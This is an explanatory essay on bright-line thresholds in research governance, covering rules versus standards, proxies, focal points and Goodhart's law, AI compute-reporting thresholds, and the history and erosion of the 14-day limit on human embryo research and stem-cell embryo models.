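# Bright-line thresholds in research governance: how they are set, gamed and revised, from embryos and pathogens to AI

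## What is a bright-line threshold, and why govern research with one?

A bright line is a rule whose trigger anyone can check with little judgement, such as a date, a number or an entry on a list. Its opposite in law is a standard, such as "do not run experiments whose risks outweigh their benefits", which somebody has to interpret case by case. Much oversight of research relies on standards, which committees apply to each proposal. For a few kinds of research, though, governments and scientific bodies have drawn bright lines. Many countries forbid growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The US government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold. A 2012 US policy required extra review of seven kinds of experiment, including those that help a pathogen spread or resist a vaccine. In 2023 a US executive order required companies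 to report to the government any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

People worry about what an AI model might be able to do after a certain amount of training. The number of operations used to train it is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the harm or wrong that matters. Most of the strengths and weaknesses of bright lines come from relying on proxies.

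### Rules and standards

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Schauer (1991) compared two instructions for a police officer. Under the first, she tickets all drivers who exceed 55 miles an hour, and no others. She has to find out how fast each car is going, but she has no say over what speed is too fast or who deserves to be excused. Under the second, she must "ensure safe driving" and decide for herself what that means for each car. Schauer places the two on a continuum and is mainly interested in how they allocate power. Whoever sets a numerical limit makes the decision in advance, whereas a standard leaves it to the officer. Similarly, a 14-day limit on embryo research gives an ethics committee no say over whether an experiment may continue to day 15.

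Rules and standards also put costs on different people. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal commands, that rules typically cost more to create because the rule-maker has to settle in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more afterwards, because the people subject to them have to guess how they apply to their plans, and an adjudicator has to give them content once those people have acted. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to conform to a rule if they can find out cheaply what it means for them. He also distinguishes the choice between rules and standards from the question of simplicity. A list of pathogens with dozens of entries and exemptions is complicated, but it is still a rule because somebody fixed its content beforehand.

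Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rule takes 600 hours of expert time to write and a standard takes 100, and that each case takes 1 hour to settle under the rule and 11 under the standard. The rule takes 500 more hours at the start but saves 10 hours a case, so it breaks even after 50 cases. Speeding produces that many cases in a morning, but experiments that come up five times a year take a decade to do so, by which time the techniques may have changed enough that somebody has to rewrite the rule. Judged on administrative time alone, the argument for bright lines is therefore weaker in research than in traffic.

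Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reached a similar view about the most capable AI systems. They call standards "principles". They argue that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They advised beginning mostly with broad principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how companies comply, and moving towards rules as understanding improves. They list the assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. But they also assume that regulators lack expertise and information, which counts against the advice because such regulators will find principles especially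 hard to enforce. They therefore call for regulatory capacity to be built up urgently. Until it is, a crude number that an outsider can check may be the only requirement that can be enforced.

### What a proxy gets wrong

Any threshold set on a proxy will cover some cases it need not (over-inclusion) and miss some it should cover (under-inclusion). Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some seventeen-year-olds who do not. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, allows a bear. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in circumstances nobody imagined when writing it, and these arise regularly in research because finding new techniques is part of the work.

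Schauer argues that if officials could ignore a rule whenever it failed to serve its purpose, it would no longer be a rule. If they go back to the underlying purpose every time, they are applying a standard, and the rule is only a rule of thumb. A rule exists to the extent that people follow it even where it gives a worse result than its purpose would. In a review of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew explains that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. Counterexamples raise the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

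The two errors are not equally easy to correct on the spot. An official enforcing a "no dogs" rule seems to claim less power by admitting a guide dog than by excluding a bear. Schauer cautions that this impression depends on a view about which official mistakes are worse. Still, the impression suggests that regulators will find it easier to exempt a harmless project than to stop a dangerous one that no line covers.

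Suppose a country has 100 research projects, 10 of them dangerous. Its regulator cannot observe danger directly, so it sets a threshold on a proxy. The threshold covers 20 projects, 8 of them dangerous. Some years later, a new technique lets 4 of those 8 do the same dangerous work below the threshold.

| | Dangerous, covered | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, covered | Harmless, not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
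| Before the new technique | 8 | 2 | 12 | 78 |
| After it | 4 | 6 | 12 | 78 |

At first, a project above the line has a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a project below it has a 2.5 per cent chance. After the change, the figures are 25 per cent and about 7 per cent, and 6 of the 10 dangerous projects fall below the line, up from 2. Nobody has broken or amended the rule. Erosion is this weakening of the link between proxy and concern while the line stays where it was.

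A committee that reviews all 100 projects and misjudges one in five, whether dangerous or harmless, would catch 8 of the 10 dangerous projects and wrongly flag 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The fresh line also caught 8, with 12 false alarms and without 100 reviews. The eroded line caught only 4, so the committee does much better than that, as long as its members understand the new technique as well as they understood the old one. Which is preferable depends on how good the reviewers are and how outdated the line is, and both can change.

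### Why an arbitrary line can hold

A line may be worth keeping because people can count on each other to notice it, regardless of how well it sorts projects. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, asked how people who cannot communicate manage to agree. He gave informal groups of respondents small puzzles. In one, two commanders each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy without consulting each other, and their troops would clash unless the lines matched. Of the people who played one commander, 14 of 22 drew the line exactly along the river on the map, as did 14 of the 23 who played the other. Those who avoided the river drew 14 different lines between them. The river was a focal point, a solution conspicuous enough that each player could count on the other noticing it, even though it was not especially fair to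 either side.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter when people can talk. Someone who has been demanding 60 per cent and retreats to 50 can stop there, but if he retreats to 49 the other side will expect him to keep sliding. A negotiator can defend a focal point by asking, "If not here, where?" A research limit can likewise survive even if everyone admits that a slightly different one would have been as good, because each party fears what would follow from giving way. Schelling also warned that breaching a limit may collapse it, leaving a worse limit or none, and may weaken other limits that nobody has yet broken.

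Schelling's argument is awkward for numerical thresholds, because he held that stable limits have to be qualitative and discrete. There is no natural break between a small nuclear weapon and a slightly larger one, so he doubted that anyone could plausibly define a limit on nuclear weapons other than not using them at all. Days of embryo growth and numbers of computing operations have no natural breaks either. But Schelling also noticed that people are drawn to round numbers. He asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would hypothetically receive if they all named the same one, and 38 chose a power of ten. There are many powers of ten, though, and the most popular choice, $1,000,000, got only 12 votes. The European Union's AI Act and the US order also use different powers of ten, 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

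Schelling's samples were small and, in his own word, unscientific, and he was writing about adversaries with no common authority. A parliament can impose a line whether or not it is a focal point. His argument applies to research later, when scientists or companies press for a slightly looser limit and legislators need a reason to refuse.

### Goodhart's law

A visible line has the drawback that the people it governs can see it too. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, each choosing the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently by the economist Charles Goodhart, reports that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the measures the banks had picked fared worst. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that any observed regularity "will tend to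 collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The account describes this as a throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's from 1997, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice.

A half-joke about money is weak evidence for a general law, and it doesn't explain why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, using a model close to a bright line. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and permits whatever scores at least some cut-off c. In the first and simplest case, M is G plus random noise, so selecting for high M selects partly for noise. No imperfect measure can avoid this. Second, the relationship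 between M and G may fail outside the range where people observed it. Third, the regulator's own intervention can break the relationship, as when someone picks a windy site and builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. Fourth, other people with their own goals may act on the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

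In the 100-project example, the 12 harmless projects fall above the line because of noise. If the scientists on the 4 projects that slipped below it adopted the new technique simply because it was better, the cause was erosion, a change of conditions. If they adopted it to escape the line, they were gaming it, which means arranging or describing work so that it falls outside a line without making it any less dangerous. The two can look identical to a regulator, but they need different remedies. Better measurement can repair erosion, while people who are gaming a line will look for a way round the new measure too.

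In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and that harm is more likely if the gap is occasionally enormous (a long-tailed distribution). Their result concerns a measure that somebody pushes as far as possible. A laboratory facing a cut-off only needs to get to the right side of it, so most of the distortion will probably occur close to the line.

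### Triggers and bans

Some bright-line thresholds ban any research that crosses them, while others only trigger a duty such as review, registration or reporting. The 14-day limit is a ban. The 10^26 figure in the executive order was a trigger, and so were the seven kinds of experiment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines the thresholds emerging in AI regulation as preset values above which extra safety measures become necessary. Under that definition they are triggers too, whether they are set in terms of risk, capability or amount of computing.

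The difference matters most for over-inclusion. If the line in the example is a ban, it stops 12 harmless projects, but if it is a trigger, those 12 teams only have to fill in forms and wait. A regulator can therefore set a trigger lower, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful projects. Teams also gain less from gaming a trigger, because evading it saves them some paperwork rather than letting them do forbidden work. But a trigger by itself does not decide whether the research should go ahead. Under the EU's AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, report serious incidents, and assess and mitigate the risks. How much mitigation is enough is a matter of judgement, so this kind of arrangement uses a rule to decide whom to examine and a standard to decide what they must do.

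A trigger can also cancel an exemption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the same Act exempts open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from its transparency duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

### Ways round a line and ways to revise it

There are four main ways round a bright line:

- Staying just under it. A company that had planned a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations trims it to 0.9 × 10^26. This counts as gaming only if the smaller model is about as dangerous as the larger one would have been.
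- Falling outside its definition. Scientists work with something that raises the same concern but does not meet the wording, such as an unlisted relative of a listed pathogen, or a structure grown from stem cells that imitates an embryo.
- Classifying one's own work as exempt. This is possible wherever the people doing the research make the first judgement about whether the rule applies to them.
- Moving to another jurisdiction, where the line is higher or does not exist.

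Some ways of avoiding a threshold are easier to detect than others. Anyone with the figures can see many projects bunched just below a number, but a generous self-classification may be discovered only through an audit. Work that falls outside a definition can be entirely open and lawful. When researchers move abroad, their former regulator may no longer be able to see their work at all. This is one way a threshold can do harm in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong sense, if the new laboratory is less safe than the old one.

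An eroded line still binds until somebody revises it. Schauer gives the example of the US Constitution, which set the minimum age for senators at thirty in 1787 as a rough test of maturity. If Congress decided that thirty-five was now a better test and simply applied it, people would say Congress had acted wrongly, however sound its reasoning about maturity. Only someone with the authority to revise a line can do so, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, accordingly recommends that any threshold written into an auditing requirement be open to change. The paper defends imperfect proxies as easier to administer and more predictable for companies, and uses the computing that goes into a language model's initial training to show how a proxy can go wrong.

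The easiest revision is to move the number. In the 100-project example, the regulator could lower the line far enough to cover the 4 dangerous projects that fell below it. If that also brings in 20 harmless projects, 8 of the 40 projects covered will be dangerous, compared with the same 8 out of 20 originally. The next technique may then require another move. Schelling's problem also applies, because moving the number once gives people reason to ask why it should not move again.

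Changing what is measured can restore the link between proxy and danger, but it requires a new rule, which lacks whatever authority the old one had gained from familiarity. The remaining option is to replace the line with case review. Case review can handle unforeseen techniques if the reviewers understand them, but it brings back the drawbacks that Kaplow attributes to standards. In a milder version, which Schauer thinks describes much of American law, officials follow the rule unless there is an obvious and very strong reason not to, and they do not go looking for one.

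## Why was the limit on embryo research set at 14 days?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means mixing eggs and sperm in a laboratory dish and placing a resulting embryo in a woman's womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. IVF also gave scientists living human embryos to study, and no country had a law about what they could do with them. In 1990 the UK made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. People were worried about the embryo's moral status, but nobody can measure that, so its age became the proxy.

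### The number in the American report of 1979

The US government had made no new grants for IVF research since August 1975, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. Its health department could not fund such work until an Ethics Advisory Board had judged whether it was acceptable. The board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 pieces of correspondence. In its May 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, the board agreed that the embryo "is entitled to profound respect", though not necessarily to all the rights of a person. It found the research acceptable, by which it meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted".

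One of the board's conditions was that nobody should sustain an embryo in the laboratory past the stage at which implantation in the womb is normally complete, which it gave in brackets as 14 days after fertilisation. Its commentary on the conditions does not defend the number. The closest the board comes to a defence is citing Charles Curran's view that truly human life is present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation. Other writers it cites would have drawn the line elsewhere. Leon Kass opposed all invasive research on embryos. Samuel Gorovitz thought sentience, the capacity to feel, was what mattered. On the board's reading, that might not arise until the eighth or tenth week, although Gorovitz preferred a much earlier limit.

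### How the Warnock Committee arrived at it

The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock and published the committee's report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). The committee had sixteen members, and its most senior scientist was the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019), the sociologist Sarah Franklin reconstructed the committee's discussions from declassified government files.

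The committee spent the whole of 9 November 1983 on embryo research. Its first paper was a count of letters received: 8 supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposed experiments on embryos. Warnock had told the committee's civil servants privately that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage, but one of them noted that she seemed to accept that public feeling required a cut-off. In their briefing, the civil servants offered three possible cut-offs: five to six days, when implantation begins; eleven to twelve, when it ends; or fourteen. They also warned that people tended to propose cut-offs based on how long an embryo could then survive in the laboratory, and that a technical breakthrough could overturn the reasoning behind such limits.

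*Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015), a study of the submissions the committee received, reports that a health board and a medical college in Scotland suggested a limit of 21 days. Glasgow University's medical faculty wanted research to stop before implantation. But the Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association had recently published guidelines that set the limit at 14 days, and several organisations endorsed them. The committee settled on 14 days in December 1983, after some members said that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. The number was therefore already familiar on both sides of the Atlantic, and the committee largely had to find out whether it could be justified.

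The committee relied on Anne McLaren to explain the first weeks of embryo development. She did so with diagrams, and drafted the passage on it in the final report. Warnock (2001), in *Anne McLaren as Teacher*, recalled that she had almost no scientific education herself, and that most of the public pictured an early embryo as a curled-up fetus, the logo of one campaign against research. Franklin thinks that McLaren's discussion paper "Where to Draw the Line?" probably supplied the committee's whole line of argument, but no copy has turned up.

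### What the biology does and does not justify

McLaren's passage in the committee's report gives the following timetable.

| Days after fertilisation | Development |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | The embryo reaches the womb |
| 6 | Implantation begins |
| 11–13 | Implantation is complete |
| 14–15 | The primitive streak appears; last stage at which identical twins can form |
| 17 | The neural groove, the first sign of a nervous system, appears |
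| 22–23 | The neural folds, which fuse to form the forerunner of the spinal cord, have developed |

In a pregnancy, implantation matters because an embryo that fails to implant is lost. The American board cited an estimate that only 37 per cent of fertilised eggs lead to a live birth, with heavy losses in the first two weeks. Someone who thinks an embryo's claim to protection grows with its chance of being born therefore has reason to treat the end of implantation as significant. But an embryo in a dish cannot implant, so the milestone only marks what would have happened to it in a womb. Implantation also ends a day or more before day 14.

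The argument from twins is that until the primitive streak forms, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one individual, two or none. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled that this argument persuaded most members that 14 days was "as good a cut-off point as any". It supports the claim that no particular individual exists yet. The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Hammond-Browning sets out, replied that the embryo has the same potential before the streak as after it. The streak only shows how many potential people there are, and it is hard to see why uncertainty between one and two should make an embryo less worth protecting.

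The primitive streak forms when cells heap up at one end of the embryonic disc, the small plate of cells from which the body develops. Most cells in the embryo before this point go on to form the placenta and membranes, so McLaren could describe the streak as the first recognisable feature of the "embryo proper". The streak is a useful landmark because it is visible, but the disc forms earlier, and development continues without a break through both events. Croft said in 2008 that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special."

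The strongest reason to think that research before day 14 cannot hurt the embryo is that the embryo has no nervous system yet. But that reasoning would also allow research until at least day 17, and probably for weeks longer, because the nervous system begins as a groove in a sheet of cells, which cannot feel anything. The 14-day limit therefore provides a safety margin.

These four facts point to a period around the end of the second week, but someone who accepts all of them could still choose day 12 or day 16. Whether the law should protect an embryo more after that period than before it depends on a moral view, and biology can establish only when the developments relevant to that view occur.

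### Warnock's defence of counting days

Warnock thought the committee had to decide when in its development an embryo comes to merit protection. She considered "When does life begin?" the wrong question because development is gradual. She did not claim that an embryo changes completely on day 14, but the committee called in its report for "some precise decision" to allay public anxiety.

In a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, Warnock said the limit had to be a number of days because a rule based on a stage of development would always be open to dispute. Another scientist might find a different stage that seemed more important, or a researcher might say that a particular embryo was developing late. The committee needed a limit for which someone could "count the days on the calendar" and say that the embryo must now be destroyed. An inspector can apply such a limit knowing only when fertilisation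 took place, without examining the embryo or judging its moral worth.

This is a good argument for a bright line, but it supports 10 or 20 days equally well. The case for 14 rests on the biology and on scientists and doctors already using the number, which made it something like a Schelling focal point. Counting days also has a drawback, because embryos develop at different speeds and a slow one reaches the limit before its primitive streak has formed.

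### Dissent and the "pre-embryo"

Seven of the sixteen members dissented from the recommendations on embryo research. Three opposed any research that would destroy an embryo, because they thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from infertility treatment but objected to creating embryos for research. The members disagreed about whether research should happen and on which embryos, but hardly about the number of days.

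The committee's vocabulary caused a separate quarrel. At the first meeting, its members had agreed to use "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week. A briefing paper for the November 1983 meeting added that the "embryo proper" can be identified only later, and called the time before that "pre-embryonic". Supporters of research later used the term "pre-embryo", and opponents attacked the distinction as spurious. The distinction has a factual basis, since most of the early cells never become part of the fetus. But the cells that form the fetus descend from the same fertilised egg, and renaming the first two weeks does not show how to treat what is alive then. The law that Parliament eventually passed uses "embryo" both before and after the 14-day limit.

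### From the report to the Act

The report met a hostile Parliament. Before the Commons debated it in November 1984, MPs presented petitions from constituents who wanted embryos protected, according to Hansard. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to end research on IVF embryos. The bill did not become law, but it alarmed scientists into campaigning. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the later change of mood to unity among the scientists and growing divisions among religious groups. Supporters had begun by talking about infertility, but by the end they talked mostly about preventing inherited disease. McLaren spent more than five years explaining embryology to MPs, schoolchildren and conferences. When the government's bill reached the House of Lords, Warnock thought John Habgood, the Archbishop of York, who had trained as a biologist,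 spoke most effectively for the gradual view of development.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* became law on 1 November 1990. Section 3, as first passed, prohibited creating, keeping or using an embryo outside the body without a licence, and no licence could authorise keeping or using one "after the appearance of the primitive streak". The streak was taken to have appeared no later than the end of 14 days, counting from the day the egg and sperm were mixed and excluding any time in storage. If they were mixed on 1 March and the embryo was never frozen, the last permitted day was 14 March at the latest. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* changed the starting point to the day on which the process of creating the embryo began, which also covers cloned embryos, since they do not come from mixing egg and sperm.

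The limit is therefore the appearance of the primitive streak or the end of day 14, whichever comes first, so researchers can't keep an embryo longer by claiming that it is developing slowly. Franklin has written elsewhere, in a passage Hammond-Browning quotes, that the appearance of the streak is legally irrelevant because the Act replaced it with a period of time. That is nearly true in practice, but an embryo that developed quickly and showed a streak on day 13 would have to be destroyed that day.

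Breaking the limit carries up to ten years in prison, a fine or both, under section 41 of the Act. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to issue licences and inspect laboratories, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes it as the first regulator of its kind in the world. The authority has discretion over projects that stay within 14 days, but only Parliament can change the limit.

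### The spread of the rule, and the American exception

More than a dozen countries now restrict embryo research to the first 14 days, by Franklin's count. Canada and Australia set the limit in statute, while China and India set it in guidelines, which are easier to revise but carry weaker penalties. Other countries are stricter, including Germany, which prohibits embryo research altogether. In *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, Franklin and the lawyer Emily Jackson call the rule the de facto global standard. According to the BioNews review *The 14 Day Rule and Human Embryo Research*, they see it as a social contract in which the public gives its trust in exchange for limits on what scientists may do.

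An official body in the United States was the first to propose the 14-day limit, but the country never made it law. The government did not settle on a clear response to the 1979 report, and the biologist Clifford Grobstein complained in The Scientist's *Research on the Unborn* that public policy had become ambiguous and even confused. Since 1996 Congress has barred the health department from funding research that creates or destroys embryos of any age. Privately funded scientists face no federal time limit, although some states have restrictions. In 2004 the President's Council on Bioethics recommended a limit of between 10 and 14 days after fertilisation, but Congress did not enact one.

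### Objections to the line

People who believe that an embryo has full moral status from fertilisation think the rule permits wrongful research during the first 14 days. Several religious and medical groups told the committee that embryos cannot consent to research. Hammond-Browning answers that newborn babies cannot either, and that the law lets others consent for people who lack the capacity. This only partly answers the objection, because a parent who consents to research on a baby is not agreeing to the baby's destruction. The American board noted that many embryos die naturally, but a high natural death rate does not usually make killing acceptable.

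The better reply is political. The submissions show that the British public held irreconcilable views about the embryo, and a law based on any one of them would have imposed that view on everyone else. Hammond-Browning adds that declaring embryos to be persons from conception, or to have no status before birth, would also have reopened the law on abortion. The committee said it would skip the question of when personhood begins and ask how it is right to treat an embryo. Harris thought the second question could not be answered without the first. He was right that the committee had left the philosophical questions unsettled, but it was advising ministers on a law, and research was already going on without one.

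Others supported research but objected to the line. After the report came out, several organisations called 14 days arbitrary or too rigid. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to supervise a time limit that was not fixed in law. That would have made the limit easier to correct as knowledge improved, but also easier to loosen when researchers pressed for it. Franklin accepts that the line is arbitrary and argues that this is a strength, because a law has to be changeable to last. Her argument would be stronger if the committee had said so at the time. Instead, it gave a biological rationale for the limit, which she concedes undervalued the social agreement on which the rule depended.

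A British humanist society made the sharpest objection. It argued that a legal limit on something scientists could already do would obstruct legitimate research, while a limit beyond what was technically possible would restrain nothing now and might do harm later, because legislators could not know what they were forbidding. Supporters answered that a limit could reassure the public even if no scientist had yet reached it. Parliament was more likely to allow research if it could also say where research would stop.

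The 14-day limit was plainly of the second kind. In 1979 the American board noted that nobody could culture a human embryo beyond the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms before implantation. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos* recounts that for decades afterwards embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most. That was more than a week short of the legal limit. Embryonic stem cells, which later became a main reason for the research, come from embryos about five days old. When the President's Council made its proposal in 2004, its deputy staff director, Yuval Levin, said the recommendations "don't limit research as it's practiced now", according to McCook's *Panel limits use of embryos*.

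In the exchange that Franklin and Jackson describe, scientists therefore gained legal permission for all the embryo research they were able to do at the time, and gave up only research that was beyond their abilities. This helps to explain why they campaigned for the Act, and why so many governments found the limit easy to copy. The fact that scientists complied for a quarter of a century is also poor evidence that the rule could hold them back. In 2015, Hammond-Browning wrote that there were still no serious calls to extend the limit. A year later, researchers reported keeping human embryos alive for 13 days.

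## What happened to the 14-day rule when embryos could be kept alive longer?

On 4 May 2016 two groups reported that they had kept human embryos developing in the laboratory for about two weeks, which meant scientists could now reach the 14-day limit. The previous record was nine days, and seven was far more common, according to *Human embryos grown in lab for 13 days*, a news report by the Progress Educational Trust, the British charity that publishes BioNews.

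### The experiments of 2016

At about a week old, an embryo has to attach itself to the womb to develop further. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory at the University of Cambridge had found a way to get mouse embryos past this point in a dish. Morris (2017), in *Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days*, explains that it was crucial to use serum from human umbilical cords and a gel of the right stiffness for the embryo to attach to. About 80 per cent of the mouse embryos attached, and around half of those went on to take the right shape. When the laboratory turned to human embryos, it taught the method to a second group, at Rockefeller University in New York, so that they could reproduce the result.

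In *Self-organization of the in vitro attached human embryo*, Deglincerti, Croft and colleagues (2016) at Rockefeller found that 70 per cent of their human embryos attached to the dish by day 8. They preserved and stained some every other day to see which kinds of cell had formed. By day 10 the embryos had a flat disc of two cell layers with a cavity on either side, the beginnings of the amniotic sac and the yolk sac. By day 12 the outer cells had started to resemble an early placenta, with small gaps where the mother's blood vessels would normally grow in. The embryos organised themselves without signals from the womb, which the Rockefeller scientists had expected them to need at this stage. The day 10 findings come from only four embryos, and the day 12 findings from two. In *Self-organization of the human embryo in the absence of maternal tissues*, Shahbazi, Jedrusik and Vuoristo (2016)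 in Cambridge described many of the same landmarks.

The 14-day rule held in its first real test, even where it was voluntary. The Cambridge group grew embryos up to day 13, just inside the British legal limit. Deglincerti and colleagues at Rockefeller stopped on day 14, although no federal law required this. They cited guidelines from the US National Academies and from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body whose recommendations have no legal force.

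Stopping at day 14 may not have deprived the scientists of much. By then the eight Rockefeller embryos no longer corresponded to anything in normal development, which the team blamed on the limitations of its flat culture dish. *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule*, published in 2022, attributes the end of the experiments to ethics rather than technical infeasibility, but at Rockefeller the culture method was failing at about the time the rule required the team to stop.

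Methods have improved since. *Modeling Post-Implantation Mammalian Embryogenesis Using Advanced In Vitro Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a three-dimensional system that raised embryo survival, but only to 23.4 per cent. Other scientists have kept monkey embryos alive to about day 27, though not reliably. Reviewers for *The 14-day rule for embryo research*, a 2025 briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, found no study in which anyone had grown a human embryo past day 14, even in countries that might allow it. How long a human embryo could survive in a dish is therefore unknown.

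Once embryos could be kept alive longer, the 14-day rule meant that scientists had to destroy embryos they might have gone on studying. Longer culture did not weaken the limit, because a 14-day embryo is the same thing it was in 1984, but a different technique did.

### Embryos without eggs or sperm

Some stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body. Under the right conditions, a clump of them will form something like an early embryo without any egg or sperm. In March 2021 two teams published models of the human blastocyst, the stage just before implantation. Jun Wu's group in Texas grew its models from stem cells. Jose Polo's group at Monash University in Australia made its models, called iBlastoids, by reprogramming adult skin cells.

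The methods developed for embryos can help such models develop a little further. *Modeling human pregastrulation development by 3D culture of blastoids* reports that about 80 per cent of its models attached to the dish within a day. From the third day they released the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, which the team showed with an ordinary test kit.

In 2023 several groups modelled the embryo after implantation, skipping the blastocyst stage. In *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages*, Pedroza, Gassaloglu and colleagues at Yale (2023) got stem cells to form three-dimensional structures that reproduced some of the main events of that period. Zernicka-Goetz's group published another model. The most complete model, from Jacob Hanna's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had counterparts of the placenta and yolk sac as well as the embryo itself. It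 resembled an embryo of about 14 days, although only around 1 per cent of the clumps of cells developed properly. Other models, known as gastruloids, resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days but generally lack the region where the brain would form and the tissues an embryo needs to implant.

The 14-day rule is simple because anyone can count the days, but embryo models grown from stem cells have no day of fertilisation to count from. Hanna's models reached the equivalent of day 14 after eight days of growth. A regulator who applied a 14-day limit to time spent in the dish would let them develop well beyond the stage at which an embryo has to be destroyed.

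### Is a model an embryo?

British law defines an embryo largely by where it comes from. The definition covers fertilised eggs and eggs undergoing any other process that could produce an embryo, such as cloning. Embryo models grown from stem cells involve no egg, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics told the government in 2026 that research on them falls outside the existing regulatory framework. McKay (2026) reports in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no law in the United States specifies when a replica stops being a replica. The congressional ban on funding embryo research covers organisms derived from ordinary human cells "by any other means", so whether it applies to a model made from such cells depends on whether the model is an organism.

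Under Australian law, an embryo is any entity that has a human genome, has begun organised development by whatever process, and has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The committee that licenses embryo research there decided that iBlastoids met this definition, so anyone making them needed an embryo research licence and had to observe the 14-day limit. According to the Nuffield Council, this kind of interpretation has effectively halted research on embryo models in Australia.

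Each definition of an embryo has a weakness. An inspector can easily check whether something came from an egg, but that test would exclude a model however closely it resembled an embryo. A test of potential can cover techniques that legislators never imagined, but somebody has to judge the potential. The decisive experiment would be to put a human model into a womb, which all the proposed rules forbid. In 2023 Chinese researchers put monkey models into eight female monkeys. Three showed signs of early pregnancy, but none of the models became a fetus. This is evidence that those models were not embryos in the sense most people care about, but it is much weaker evidence about the models that scientists will be able to make in ten years.

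Researchers who use embryo models are not necessarily gaming the rule. They publish openly, and they use models partly to destroy fewer embryos. But anyone who believes that a 20-day embryo deserves protection because of its characteristics, rather than how it was made, has reason to worry about a model that resembles one closely enough.

In Britain, the Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, tried to fill the gap in 2024 by publishing a voluntary code of practice for embryo models. The code asks researchers to submit projects to an oversight committee and to justify how long they intend to grow a model, but it sets no single time limit for all models. It rules out putting a model into the womb of a woman or an animal. Because the code is voluntary, its main sanctions are those that funders, universities and journals choose to impose.

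In 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction it had used since 2021 between "integrated" embryo models, which represented the whole embryo including its supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" ones, which did not. Integrated models had needed full review, while non-integrated ones only had to be reported. Techniques soon blurred this line, since a model could include some supporting tissues and lack others. Every three-dimensional model now needs a scientific rationale, a defined endpoint and appropriate oversight. The society kept its ban on transferring models to a womb and added a ban on growing one outside the body to the point where it might be viable.

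Those two bans are bright lines, but they are very far from current research. Only committees would decide what is allowed during the months of development between a 14-day equivalent and viability. The Nuffield Council thinks this may not last. It warned that if somebody produced a model that could feel pain, a public outcry might lead governments or courts to impose hasty restrictions. It advised Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, to put a few prohibitions into law, including the one on implantation for reproduction, and to create a "regulatory sandbox" in which to try out proportionate oversight. It thinks treating models as embryos would be disproportionate and would miss the ethical questions particular to models. Biologists have begun to look for answers to those questions in the structures themselves. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based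 embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents an ethical framework by Naomi Moris and colleagues.

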